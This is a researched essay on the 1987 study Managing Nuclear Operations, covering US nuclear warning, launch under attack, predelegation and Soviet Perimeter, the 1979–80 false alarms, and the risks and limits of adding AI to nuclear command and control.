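# Managing Nuclear Operations (1987) and its lessons for AI in nuclear command and control

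## The 1987 book and the command system it described

*Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987) is a 751-page study of how the United States ran its nuclear forces: how it kept weapons safe in peacetime, how it would learn of an attack, who could order a response, and how that order would reach the crews. Specialists now use the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) for the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Anyone deciding how far to use AI in NC3 faces three problems that the book examined at length: how to judge a warning of attack, who may act if leaders lose contact with their forces, and how command organizations behave in a crisis.

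The Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, sponsored the study with Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs. Ashton Carter, John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket edited it. Carter taught public policy at Harvard and later became secretary of defense. Steinbruner directed foreign policy studies at Brookings, and Zraket ran the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does engineering work for the government.

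The Brookings volume has twenty-two contributors, some of whom had worked in the nuclear command system. General Russell Dougherty had headed Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organization in charge of bombers and land-based missiles. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer. Others came from universities and research institutes: the political scientist Paul Bracken, the physicist Theodore Postol, the economist Thomas Schelling, and Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied since the 1950s whether US bombers could survive a surprise attack. The chapters cover topics including locking devices, radar technology, the choice of targets, Soviet practice and ways of ending a nuclear war before it became total.

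Public debate in those years was mostly about quantities such as warheads, explosive yields and the size of the two arsenals. Carter and colleagues observed that many people said command and control mattered, but few had studied it seriously. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article, Carter (1985) illustrated the neglect by noting that the command system received about ten cents of every dollar the country spent on strategic forces. Secrecy was part of the reason for the neglect. Blair had written a classified report on the system's flaws, and *Panic at the Pentagon*, a 1986 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, objected that only a handful of people knew what the report contained.

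Published studies of the nuclear command system had begun to appear before 1987. The Congressional Budget Office (1981) described the system's vulnerabilities for Congress. Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) argued that in a crisis, control on both sides would probably pass from political leaders to fragmented military commands, making political direction of a nuclear war virtually impossible. Bracken thought the greatest change in nuclear forces over twenty years was a shift "from loose to tight coupling", a phrase that a reviewer in The New York Review of Books singled out. Each side had wired its warning systems so closely to its forces that alarming news would register almost at once. Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, criticized the usual practice of measuring deterrence by the number of missiles that would survive a Soviet strike, because a surviving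 missile is useless if nobody can send it an order. Blair concluded that the weakness of the command system ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike.

Paul Davis, a Pentagon official during the Cold War and later a researcher at RAND, calls the Brookings and Harvard book "the next major contribution" after these two in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019). Other specialists soon used the book. *ICBMs and deterrence*, a 1987 journal article, drew on at least four of its chapters for an argument about whether the United States should plan to fire its missiles promptly.

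### From sensor to launch order

The book's full text is not freely available. Carter's 1985 article is the clearest open account of the command system the book analyzed. Carter divided that system into sensors, command posts, communications links, and the procedures for using them.

A Soviet attack would first show up on satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles within minutes of launch. Large ground radars would then pick up the approaching warheads. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, puts radar detection at ten to twenty minutes after launch. John Harvey, a former senior official in the defense and energy departments, also contributed to the 1987 book. The designers wanted two instruments that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one would be unlikely to mislead the other. (Carter's own chapters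 examined how far such sensors could still err.)

Command centers, the best known of them inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, would interpret the data and estimate the size and nature of the attack. Officers would then bring the president into a conference with senior advisers. Harvey describes the Cold War version of this conference as a "multiple choice test". The president would ask where the attack came from, how large it was, whether to leave Washington, what waiting would cost, and which of four retaliatory options the advisers recommended. Davis quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said in 2016 that the system "is designed for speed and decisiveness" and leaves no room for debate.

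Since Washington was an obvious target, the president might have to take part from the air. The Air Force kept a fleet of modified Boeing 747s ready as flying command posts. Such a plane was almost impossible to target once aloft, but it was in serious danger on the runway, because its crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive within ten minutes. As a backup, Strategic Air Command had kept at least one other command plane, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times since 1961, with a general on board.

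The president's decision would go out as an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order in a fixed format. What happened next depended on the weapon:

- Land-based missiles, mostly Minuteman missiles in silos, needed little more than the message itself, though it had to come very fast if they were to leave before Soviet warheads reached them.
- Bombers needed warning before they needed orders. Their crews would take off to escape destruction, fly north to assigned positions and circle there. If no message came, they would turn back.
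- Submarines were the hardest to reach, since seawater blocks nearly all radio waves. The Navy relied on aircraft that trailed an antenna several miles long and rebroadcast the order at very low frequency, while the submarine towed a receiving antenna a few meters below the surface. But submarines were also well hidden and could afford to wait.

There was little time for all this, because a land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to a 1975 RAND report in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. A president who wanted them clear of their silos therefore had to decide by about the twenty-third minute. If the radars confirmed the attack between the tenth and twentieth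 minutes, that left about three to thirteen minutes to assess it, confer and choose. These figures are rounded and assume that everyone was at their post. Against missiles from nearby submarines, there was hardly any time. Harvey thinks the worst case was a low-flying cruise missile from a submarine off the east coast, which could strike Washington with little or no warning just before an attack on the missile fields, and writes that "we never adequately solved this problem".

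Carter used a small calculation to show how much the theory of limited nuclear war asked of this chain. Strategists imagined that the Soviet Union would make a limited attack, the United States would answer in proportion, and Soviet leaders would understand the message and stop. Carter broke the story into eight steps after the Soviet decision to attack:

1. Soviet forces carry out the attack as ordered.
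2. US sensors characterize it correctly.
3. US leaders read Soviet intentions correctly.
4. US forces receive their orders.
5. Those forces carry out the counterattack as planned.
6. Soviet sensors characterize the counterattack correctly.
7. Soviet leaders read US intentions correctly.
8. Soviet forces receive the order to stand down.

If each of the eight steps has a 90 percent chance of going right, the chance that all eight do is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent, so the outcome will probably differ from the plan. Carter chose the 10 percent failure rate arbitrarily, so the result doesn't estimate real risk, but it shows how quickly small chances of failure add up when every step has to work.

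### Positive and negative control

Designers of a nuclear command system want it to provide both positive and negative control. Positive control is the assurance that forces will use nuclear weapons when they receive a legitimate order, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them by accident or without such an order. Carter phrased these as instructions to a crew, with "Do not shoot until told" for negative control and "respond reliably to authentic orders" for positive control.

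Several measures Carter describes serve negative control. Two people qualified in the same specialty must carry out any task that involves a nuclear weapon. Many weapons also have locks that prevent their crews from arming them until a higher commander sends an enabling code. In peacetime the case for such a lock is overwhelming. But if an attack kills the commanders who hold the code, or cuts the link that would carry it, the lock also stops a crew from obeying an order that the country's leaders would have wanted carried out. Similarly, a bomber crew must turn back if it hears nothing, which prevents a broken radio from starting a war but also lets an enemy turn the bombers back by disabling enough radios.

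A government that fears losing its leaders can hand out launch codes or authority in advance, but doing so increases the number of people who could launch wrongly. Davis's diagram of the system shows that a country can secure an authorized decision to retaliate either by keeping its leaders alive or by delegating their power beforehand.

Some improvements avoid the dilemma. Harvey points out that two-way links to bombers let a president send them and also recall them before they strike, and a command post that survives can both order an attack and forbid one. The conflict is sharpest where links are fragile, because designers must decide what a crew should do when it hears nothing. Spending on sturdier communications was attractive because it reduced the need to choose.

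### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before that attack destroys them. The usual case for it started from the growing accuracy of Soviet missiles, which threatened American silos. In an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), the Harvard arms control scholar Albert Carnesale listed five proposed remedies: launch the missiles promptly, defend them, hide them, harden their silos further, or reduce the Soviet threat by treaty.

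A vulnerable command system adds a second, arguably stronger reason. Before the first warheads land, the sensors work, the president is probably alive and the links to the forces are intact, but nobody can be sure of any of this afterwards. Davis recalls the standing worry that in an extreme crisis military authorities would tell a president that an attack might paralyze the command system, and that even if it still functioned, the retaliation would be much weaker. Better silos would not have solved this problem, because the vulnerability was in the means of giving the order.

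The strength of the temptation should have depended on how badly the system would have failed, and specialists disagreed about that. Blair thought effective retaliation impossible. Davis, citing Carter's chapter on command vulnerability in the 1987 book, reports that the most credible assessment of the time was less bleak. By that assessment, the United States could certainly have retaliated massively, though perhaps not coherently, especially if the attack caught its forces off alert. This is consistent with Carter's article, in which he doubted that anyone could guarantee retaliation "according to a prearranged plan", a more demanding standard than devastation. If Carter was right, a president who waited would have lost precision and many of the land-based missiles, but would not have been disarmed.

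Launch under attack also carried the danger of launching in error. Carter writes that it requires near-perfect confidence in the sensors, qualified leaders on hand at the moment of attack, and rapid transmission of the order. Steinbruner's *Launch under Attack* (1984) treated the pressure to adopt it as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, called it "hair trigger and irresponsible", as Davis recounts, but lost the argument inside the administration. The National Security Archive's documents show that the option entered US war plans and official policy under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Reagan. Davis goes further, describing it as the operational default of the Cold War, whatever policymakers had intended.

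The dispute over launch under attack continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Davis would now abolish the posture except under extreme alert, arguing that a reply to a surprise attack could reasonably wait many hours. Harvey sees value in keeping the option because an enemy planning to destroy the silos could never be sure the missiles would still be in them. But Harvey agrees that the pressure to launch quickly has eased. US land-based missiles now carry one warhead each, which makes them less attractive targets, and a growing share of the country's warheads is at sea. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while retaining the ability to do it.

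### How much of the system remains

Some observers in the 1980s argued that improving command and control would foster an illusion that leaders could control a nuclear war, and might make them readier to risk one. Carter thought this "probably too extreme a view", but he conceded that no amount of money would make nuclear war predictable and that there were no experts on it. He still favored the spending because better sensors, links and command posts would make the command system harder to disrupt and leave an attacker less certain of the results. He also argued that the same equipment helps to prevent unauthorized use and hasty decisions in peacetime and crises.

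Much of that equipment has lasted for decades. In 2019 Harvey called the existing system "fundamentally the same" as the one in place since the 1970s. Harvey cites Carter's Scientific American article for a description of the system and does not mention the 1987 book. The judgment is therefore good evidence that the architecture in that article has lasted, but only indirect evidence about the book's more detailed chapters. It also applies only to the architecture, since engineers have replaced some components and the electronics range in age from the 1960s to the present.

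The demands on the system have changed more than its layout. In 2022 Brookings published Glaser, Long and Radzinsky's *Managing U.S. Nuclear Operations in the 21st Century*, which the reviewer for the National Institute Press (2023) describes as an updated version of the 1987 book. In it Harvey and John Warden argue that a system built for the Cold War no longer matches the likely paths to nuclear use, and that modernization should give the president more time to gather information and deliberate. In his 2019 paper, Harvey reasons that this is because a future war might begin with cyberattacks and strikes on satellites, and the command system might already be damaged when the war reaches the nuclear stage. The president would then face what Harvey calls an "essay test", with questions about accident or intent, the state of the conventional fighting, civilian casualties, the views of allies,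 and whether the information itself is accurate. Answering them takes far more data, and more software to sort it, than the old choice among four options. Davis warns that NC3 already depends on integrated software too complex for anyone to verify fully.

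## Warning of attack: false alarms, conflicting sensors and AI

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by missing a real one. More sensitive sensors miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, called striking this balance "a continuing problem", because natural heat sources can look much like a rising missile to a satellite. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless signals or changes to the sensors, and 78 more about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. None turned out to be an attack. False alarms are most dangerous under a policy of launching under attack.

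### Carter on error

Carter discussed both kinds of error in the 1987 book. Hayes (2018) summarizes and quotes the argument in a set of lecture slides, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Satellites and radars are very unlikely to raise the same false alarm at the same moment, but this protection disappears if a shared weakness lets one fault cause errors in all of them, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

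Carter also worried that in an emergency some sensors would be right and others wrong or out of action, and officers would have to infer what was happening from the mixture. He wrote that "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm", because the sensors were too imprecise and too loosely calibrated against one another to agree. The danger was greatest if a limited nuclear attack had already begun, because real explosions would add to the confusion and officers used to inconsistent readings might mistake the limited attack for an all-out one.

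In Carter's view, better information about an attack and fewer sensor outages would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Too many extra sensors could increase both. Each added sensor creates more chances for conflicting readings and needs more software and communications to handle its data, and those shared systems can become a source of common-mode failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given occasion. The chance that both raise one at the same time is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault in shared equipment makes both sensors report an attack, a joint false alarm becomes about 100 times more likely, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault.

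Suppose also that each sensor misses a real attack 5 percent of the time. With two sensors, at least one will dissent in about 10 percent of real attacks (1 − 0.95²). With six, at least one will dissent in about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). The consequences depend on how much agreement officers demand. Without the shared fault, the chances are:

| Officers believe the alarm if | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real attack |
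|---|---|---|
| both of two sensors report it | 1 in 1 million | about 10% |
| all six sensors report it | almost none | about 26% |
| any one of six reports it | about 6 in 1,000 | almost none |
| any three of six report it | about 1 in 50 million | about 1 in 12,000 |

The three-of-six rule makes both errors less likely than the two-sensor rule does, so extra sensors are not harmful in themselves. But once the shared fault is put back into the calculation, no rule can bring the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 10,000, however many sensors there are. The table also assumes that every sensor measures the same thing at the same time, whereas a satellite and a radar detect different stages of a missile's flight. Carter's warning about redundancy is therefore most persuasive about the equipment and the human inference that extra sensors require.

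### The false alarm of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack at four command centers: NORAD (the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings), Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate site at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. NORAD alerted its interceptor forces, and ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president.

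Officers resolved the alarm by contacting the sensor sites directly. The radars had detected nothing. Hayes says the episode ended after six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, an entry in the Air Force Historical Foundation's chronology, says that the false data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to become confident that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, which is hard to reconcile with the radars detecting nothing.

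All accounts agree that simulated data reached the live displays, but they differ on how. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls the event "the training tape incident". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Davis also rejects the tape story, but he relies on the Archive, so his account is not independent support.

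Official descriptions fit the software version better, though they leave room for human error. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, found that test data had entered the live computers "inadvertently". NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, so how the data crossed over remains unknown. The Air Force's remedy, a separate $16 million test facility, made sense under either explanation because it moved testing off the live system.

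Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, recounted that an aide called national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3 a.m., waking him with news of an attack, and called off the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980. The hour makes June more likely, because PBS puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

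In November, four command centers were all displaying the output of one computer system, so they appeared to confirm one another. Carter later described this kind of common-mode failure. Officers could discover the error because the sensors remained independent and could still be reached.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Several minutes later, a display at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

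The cause was a chip worth less than fifty cents in the equipment that carried NORAD's assessments to the other command posts. To check the lines, NORAD continuously sent a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of what it was sending.

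Hart and Goldwater learned that crews had recognized the mistake within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at the command posts differed. The disagreement between displays was evidence that the alarm was false, though Carter treated such disagreement mainly as a source of confusion. Officers did not have this clue in 1979, because the test data showed the same simulated attack on every screen.

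Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the country was never close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified records. It finds that the alert lasted 33 minutes, although NORAD had reported within the first few minutes that it saw no sign of an attack. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. The timeline supports a middle view, that nobody was about to launch but officers kept following procedures long after they had good reason to disbelieve their screens.

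NORAD afterwards changed the test message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. The Air Force told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

### What AI could add

Early-warning systems already use a simple form of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that identify a missile launch, calculate its path and pass the result to human operators to check. It also describes Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. These data were previously held in separate systems.

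Newer software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect it to combine data from different sensors, distinguish warheads from decoys, flag unusual activity and confirm threats sooner. They think this would reduce false alarms.

The best case for AI starts from Carter's remedies. Carter blamed conflicting readings partly on poor calibration, and a learning program could estimate how each sensor tends to err and correct for it. Carter also wanted fewer outages, and Mishra and Reiner report that algorithms can predict equipment failures from past data. Software could also check within seconds for the three clues that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. A president may have only three to thirteen minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles, so two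 extra minutes would matter a great deal, and ruling out an attack sooner could be as valuable as confirming one sooner.

### Where AI could fail

No recording exists of a mass nuclear attack on the United States, so developers would have to train a classifier on missile tests, space launches and simulations. They would have hundreds of new examples of harmless events every year. The classifier could therefore become very good at dismissing familiar false alarms while its ability to recognize a real attack remained largely untested. It might also do badly on a repeat of the 1979 false alarm, because a classifier trained on simulated attacks would probably classify a simulated attack as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a similar mistake by older equipment in March 1980, when a system under test at a radar site not yet in operation identified one simulated target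 as real.

Shared training data could also undo the independence of the sensors' reports. US procedure, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. If one AI program interpreted the satellite data and another the radar data, but both had learned from the same library of simulated attacks, a wrong assumption in that library about how Russian or Chinese missiles behave could lead both programs to make the same mistake, even though the sensors rely on different physics. Engineers could reduce this risk by using separate training data and different designs, much as NORAD switched in June 1980 to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. This would cost more, but Davis thinks designers of NC3 should give redundancy and the avoidance of common-mode failures priority over cost-effectiveness.

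An enemy might also tamper with the evidence. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of 1980 could have handled a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data". An attacker with access to a fusion program, or a good understanding of it, might craft signals that it would classify as harmless, or cause so many false alarms that officers stopped trusting the program. Hayes also lists the danger of a "catalytic" attack, in which a group outside government tries to provoke a nuclear war between states. Such a group would want to cause a convincing false alarm, whereas a state planning a surprise attack would usually want it to go undetected. Defenses against one kind of deception can make the other easier, since a real attack is easier to hide from a program that requires more evidence before reporting one.

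The most serious difficulty is that fusion can hide disagreement between sensors. With 300 sensors, some readings will almost always conflict, and no officer could examine them all in a few minutes, so the software has to discount some. If it displays a single assessment, such as a 97 percent chance of attack, officers can't tell whether every sensor agreed or one faulty source outweighed the others. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the June 1980 screen had shown the output of a sophisticated AI algorithm instead of a row of numbers. In that case, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because its officers might not have known how the software produced the assessment.

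These weaknesses matter most for software that replaces several readings with a single assessment, and much less for software that predicts breakdowns, checks communications links or flags contradictions. A fusion program could also be useful if its display showed which sensor readings conflicted with its assessment and officers kept separate access to the original data. Such access allowed officers to reject the alarms in both 1979 and 1980.

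### How far integration had gone by late 2026

In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to the modernization of NC3, especially for collecting and processing data. Saltini and colleagues inferred that the US was probably integrating advanced AI into NC3. Some of their evidence came from related nuclear work. OpenAI had made its reasoning models available to researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories, and Anthropic was working with the government to evaluate what its model could do in the nuclear domain. These projects are evidence of official interest in AI, but not of a language model interpreting warning data.

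Two accounts from 2026 seem to differ on the use of AI in nuclear operations. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), said such use was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, including AI for NC3 cybersecurity. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, described integration as underway.

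The two accounts are compatible, because Scharre and Depp describe the Pentagon's priorities while Williams describes where AI is present at all. Williams also covers a wider area, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support (software that gathers, summarizes or ranks information for a human who decides) in all nuclear-armed states. Many of these uses are already visible in conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. An AI summary of intelligence could influence how a president interprets a warning even if the sensors use no AI. Neither account is evidence that a modern learning system decides which signals count as missile launches. The public record indicates that older automation is well established in US warning and that newer AI is entering the systems around it, but secrecy makes it hard to say how close the newer AI has come to the warning data.

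### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

Some specialists have proposed that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and allow AI into NC3 only if the whole system stays below it. Regulators of civil nuclear power use similar numerical goals for reactor accidents. The proposal is attractive because the limit would apply to the whole system, so a designer could weigh the false alarms that AI prevents against the new ones it causes.

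The annual risk of an accidental launch is hard to measure. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the roughly eighty years since 1945. If the annual risk had been constant, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 4 percent a year. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million a year would take about three million years without an accidental launch.

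Engineers usually estimate the chance of a rare disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. For nuclear warning, some data exist on the early steps. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 147 conferences about possible threats and four at the next level, which brings in senior commanders. They never held the final kind, which includes the president, so there are no data on the most important step, which is what leaders would do if an alarm persisted. Even the early figures are incomplete, because NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own computers before June 1980. Its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

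The steps are also not independent. In a crisis, there would probably be more ambiguous signals, and officers would be more willing to believe them. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would repeat the mistake in the two-sensor example, where a shared fault made the risk about 100 times higher than the apparent one in a million. AI would make the risk even harder to estimate, because every retraining can change a program's errors and make earlier test results less informative.

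A ceiling could still help engineers compare designs, and it would force them to write down which faults they assume to be independent. It would be much weaker as proof that a system is safe, and a rival government would have few ways to check it. A government would also need a matching limit on missed attacks. Otherwise the easiest way to meet the ceiling would be to make weapons very hard to launch, and a government that relies on them for deterrence is unlikely to accept that.

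## Delegation: who or what may launch if leaders are cut off

A decapitation attack aims to destroy a country's leaders and their communications so that nobody can order retaliation. In 1985 Carter listed it among the alarming possibilities that analysts had begun to discuss in public. After such an attack, the United States might have thousands of weapons and nobody able to order their use. A government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to let someone else, or a machine, launch in its place.

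### Could the Soviet Union have cut off US forces?

In the 1987 book, Carter estimated how many places a Soviet attack on the command system would have to hit. His figures, which Hayes reproduces, are notional ones for the mid-1980s. He counted 143 top-priority national command sites, 587 second-priority sites, and 1,577 communications stations, small command posts and alternate airfields. That makes 2,307 targets in the command system, compared with 1,580 among the strategic forces. Hitting each command target with two warheads would take 4,614 warheads, and doing the same to the forces would raise the total to 7,774.

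The Soviet Union could have mounted an attack on this scale, but nobody would have mistaken it for a limited one. Some US missiles would have left their silos, bombers would have taken off and submarines would have gone on alert before the attack could destroy everything. Command planes already in the air would also have escaped. Carter concluded that decapitation would fail. In Hayes's summary, "surviving, self-directed elements" of the missile, bomber and submarine forces would carry out massive retaliation, even if it came late.

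Grier, reviewing Blair's 1985 book, was much more pessimistic, writing that perhaps as few as 250 warheads might destroy US command and control. The two estimates are closer than they look, since two warheads on each of Carter's 143 top sites comes to 286. An attack of that size might have ended central direction of the war, as Blair feared, and still left many crews with weapons they could fire, which is why Carter was confident.

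Carter's reassurance therefore depends on delegation, because "self-directed" forces can retaliate only if people below the president are able to launch when nobody above them can give the order.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Formally, only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. President Kennedy saw no logical reason for it, and said of the president in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

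During much of the Cold War, presidents also gave some of this power to military commanders in advance, under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. In May 1957, President Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a lawful stand-in. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 study by Feaver and Geers that draws on declassified papers, reports that Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself. He also asked the Pentagon to make sure every commander understood them the same way. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

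Bracken, who contributed to the 1987 book, later explained the reasoning for predelegation in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019). An attack could kill the president and every legal successor, and the resulting gap in command might tempt an enemy to try it. Predelegation closed that gap, made retaliation more certain, and settled who was in charge. Without it, the power to launch might have ended up in scattered "islands", depending on which units still had working radios, and no one could have negotiated an end to the war on behalf of them all. Bracken wrote this three decades after the book, so it may not match his 1987 argument.

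The alternatives to predelegation had serious faults. The constitutional line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of these people knew the war plans. Passing command automatically down the military hierarchy would have been legally doubtful, and as communication links failed and recovered, several people might each have believed they were acting as president. Feaver and Geers point out that predelegation costs almost nothing, can be as narrow as the president likes, and lets the president take back control once communications return.

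The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these arrangements in 1976, but officials were still debating predelegation in the 1980s. Whether any predelegation remains in force is secret. Davis would now ban it except under high alert, with a possible exception for submarine commanders during periods of great tension.

### Authority and ability

Predelegation has to give a commander both the authority and the means to launch, because it is meant to work when no one can send a code to unlock the weapons. An officer whose weapon is already unlocked may be able to launch without permission. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander with predelegated power must be able to issue an order that looks legitimate to everyone further down the chain. The same commander could therefore issue an illegitimate order that looks equally legitimate. Predelegation strengthens positive control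 at the expense of negative control, and the main protection left against an unauthorized launch is the commander's integrity.

The ability to launch can also spread without any formal grant of authority. During the early Cold War, the crews of US bombers on airborne alert could physically deliver their weapons, whatever their orders. Submarine crews could launch even after losing contact with Washington. Bracken recounts that in 1961 officers told Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, that the weapons were safe and secure, but that an assistant McNamara sent to the bases found poorly implemented locks and widespread violations of the two-person rule.

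British submarines carry all the equipment they need to launch. The prime minister addresses the commander's authority to launch in a sealed letter kept on each submarine, with instructions for what to do if a nuclear war has begun.

### When states delegate

Specialists used to divide nuclear states into those that keep tight central control and those that delegate. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019), the political scientist Vipin Narang cites the 1987 book for this distinction but argues that it hides the more important question of when states delegate. He defines delegation as giving up the *ability* to prevent use, whoever has the formal authority, so by his definition every nuclear state delegates eventually.

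| When the state gives up physical control | Narang's examples | Main reason | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States in the Cold War, Britain | Confidence in crews and safeguards | Complacency, and a small risk that adds up over years |
| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea | Communications may not survive the first attacks | Units with little nuclear experience suddenly hold usable weapons |
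| Midway through a war | Plans in Israel and apartheid South Africa | Revealing or testing a weapon might bring an ally to help | The ally may act too late |
| At the last moment | China | Strong central control and no severe conventional threat | The order may never arrive |

Pakistan appears to keep its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, with some components stored apart. If the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan might assemble short-range nuclear missiles and send them toward the front with few physical locks. Narang warns that it could then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a missile battery might have to judge alone whether the advancing troops threatened the country's existence. Someone who knew only the peacetime arrangements would badly underestimate the risk.

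The claim that *every* state delegates is less informative than it sounds because it stretches the word "delegate". By Narang's own account, a Chinese missile unit probably receives the ability to launch only together with the order to launch, so it has nothing left to decide. Narang also infers most of these arrangements from each country's broader strategy, because governments hide the details. The framework is more useful for working out what to ask about a country than for describing its secret procedures.

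### Perimeter: what the Soviet Union automated

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic answer to decapitation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked once someone had activated it:

1. Sensors monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
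3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Eisenhower's instructions left a commander to judge whether an attack had happened and the leadership was out of reach. Perimeter automated that judgment, but the official still had to carry out the launch.

Perimeter also waited for physical evidence of an explosion. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would not have met this condition, since they showed missiles in flight but no explosions followed. A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch under attack, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader's survival. The system's weak point is that it treats a loss of communications as a sign that the leaders are dead, when the equipment may simply have failed. A single explosion of unclear origin,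 combined with such a failure, could have given an official in a bunker the power to start a nuclear war with very little information about what had happened.

### The case for an American dead hand

The American defense analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own dead hand. The case for such systems is that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave leaders less time to respond, which makes a first strike on the command system more likely to succeed. Automatic retaliation would remove the incentive for such a strike.

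Carter's analysis weakens this argument for the United States. He judged that decapitation would fail because the forces were too numerous and dispersed to destroy at once, and submarines can retaliate hours or days later without a machine ordering it. The large cuts in nuclear arsenals since 1987 may have made a complete disabling attack even harder. Hayes adds the 730 command sites in Carter's top two groups to the 794 US missiles and bombers planned for 2018. At two warheads per target, an attacker would need 3,048 warheads, about twice the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed Russia to deploy. This total is too high because it counts each submarine missile as a separate target, but the command sites and the 454 land-based missile launchers alone would take 2,368 warheads.

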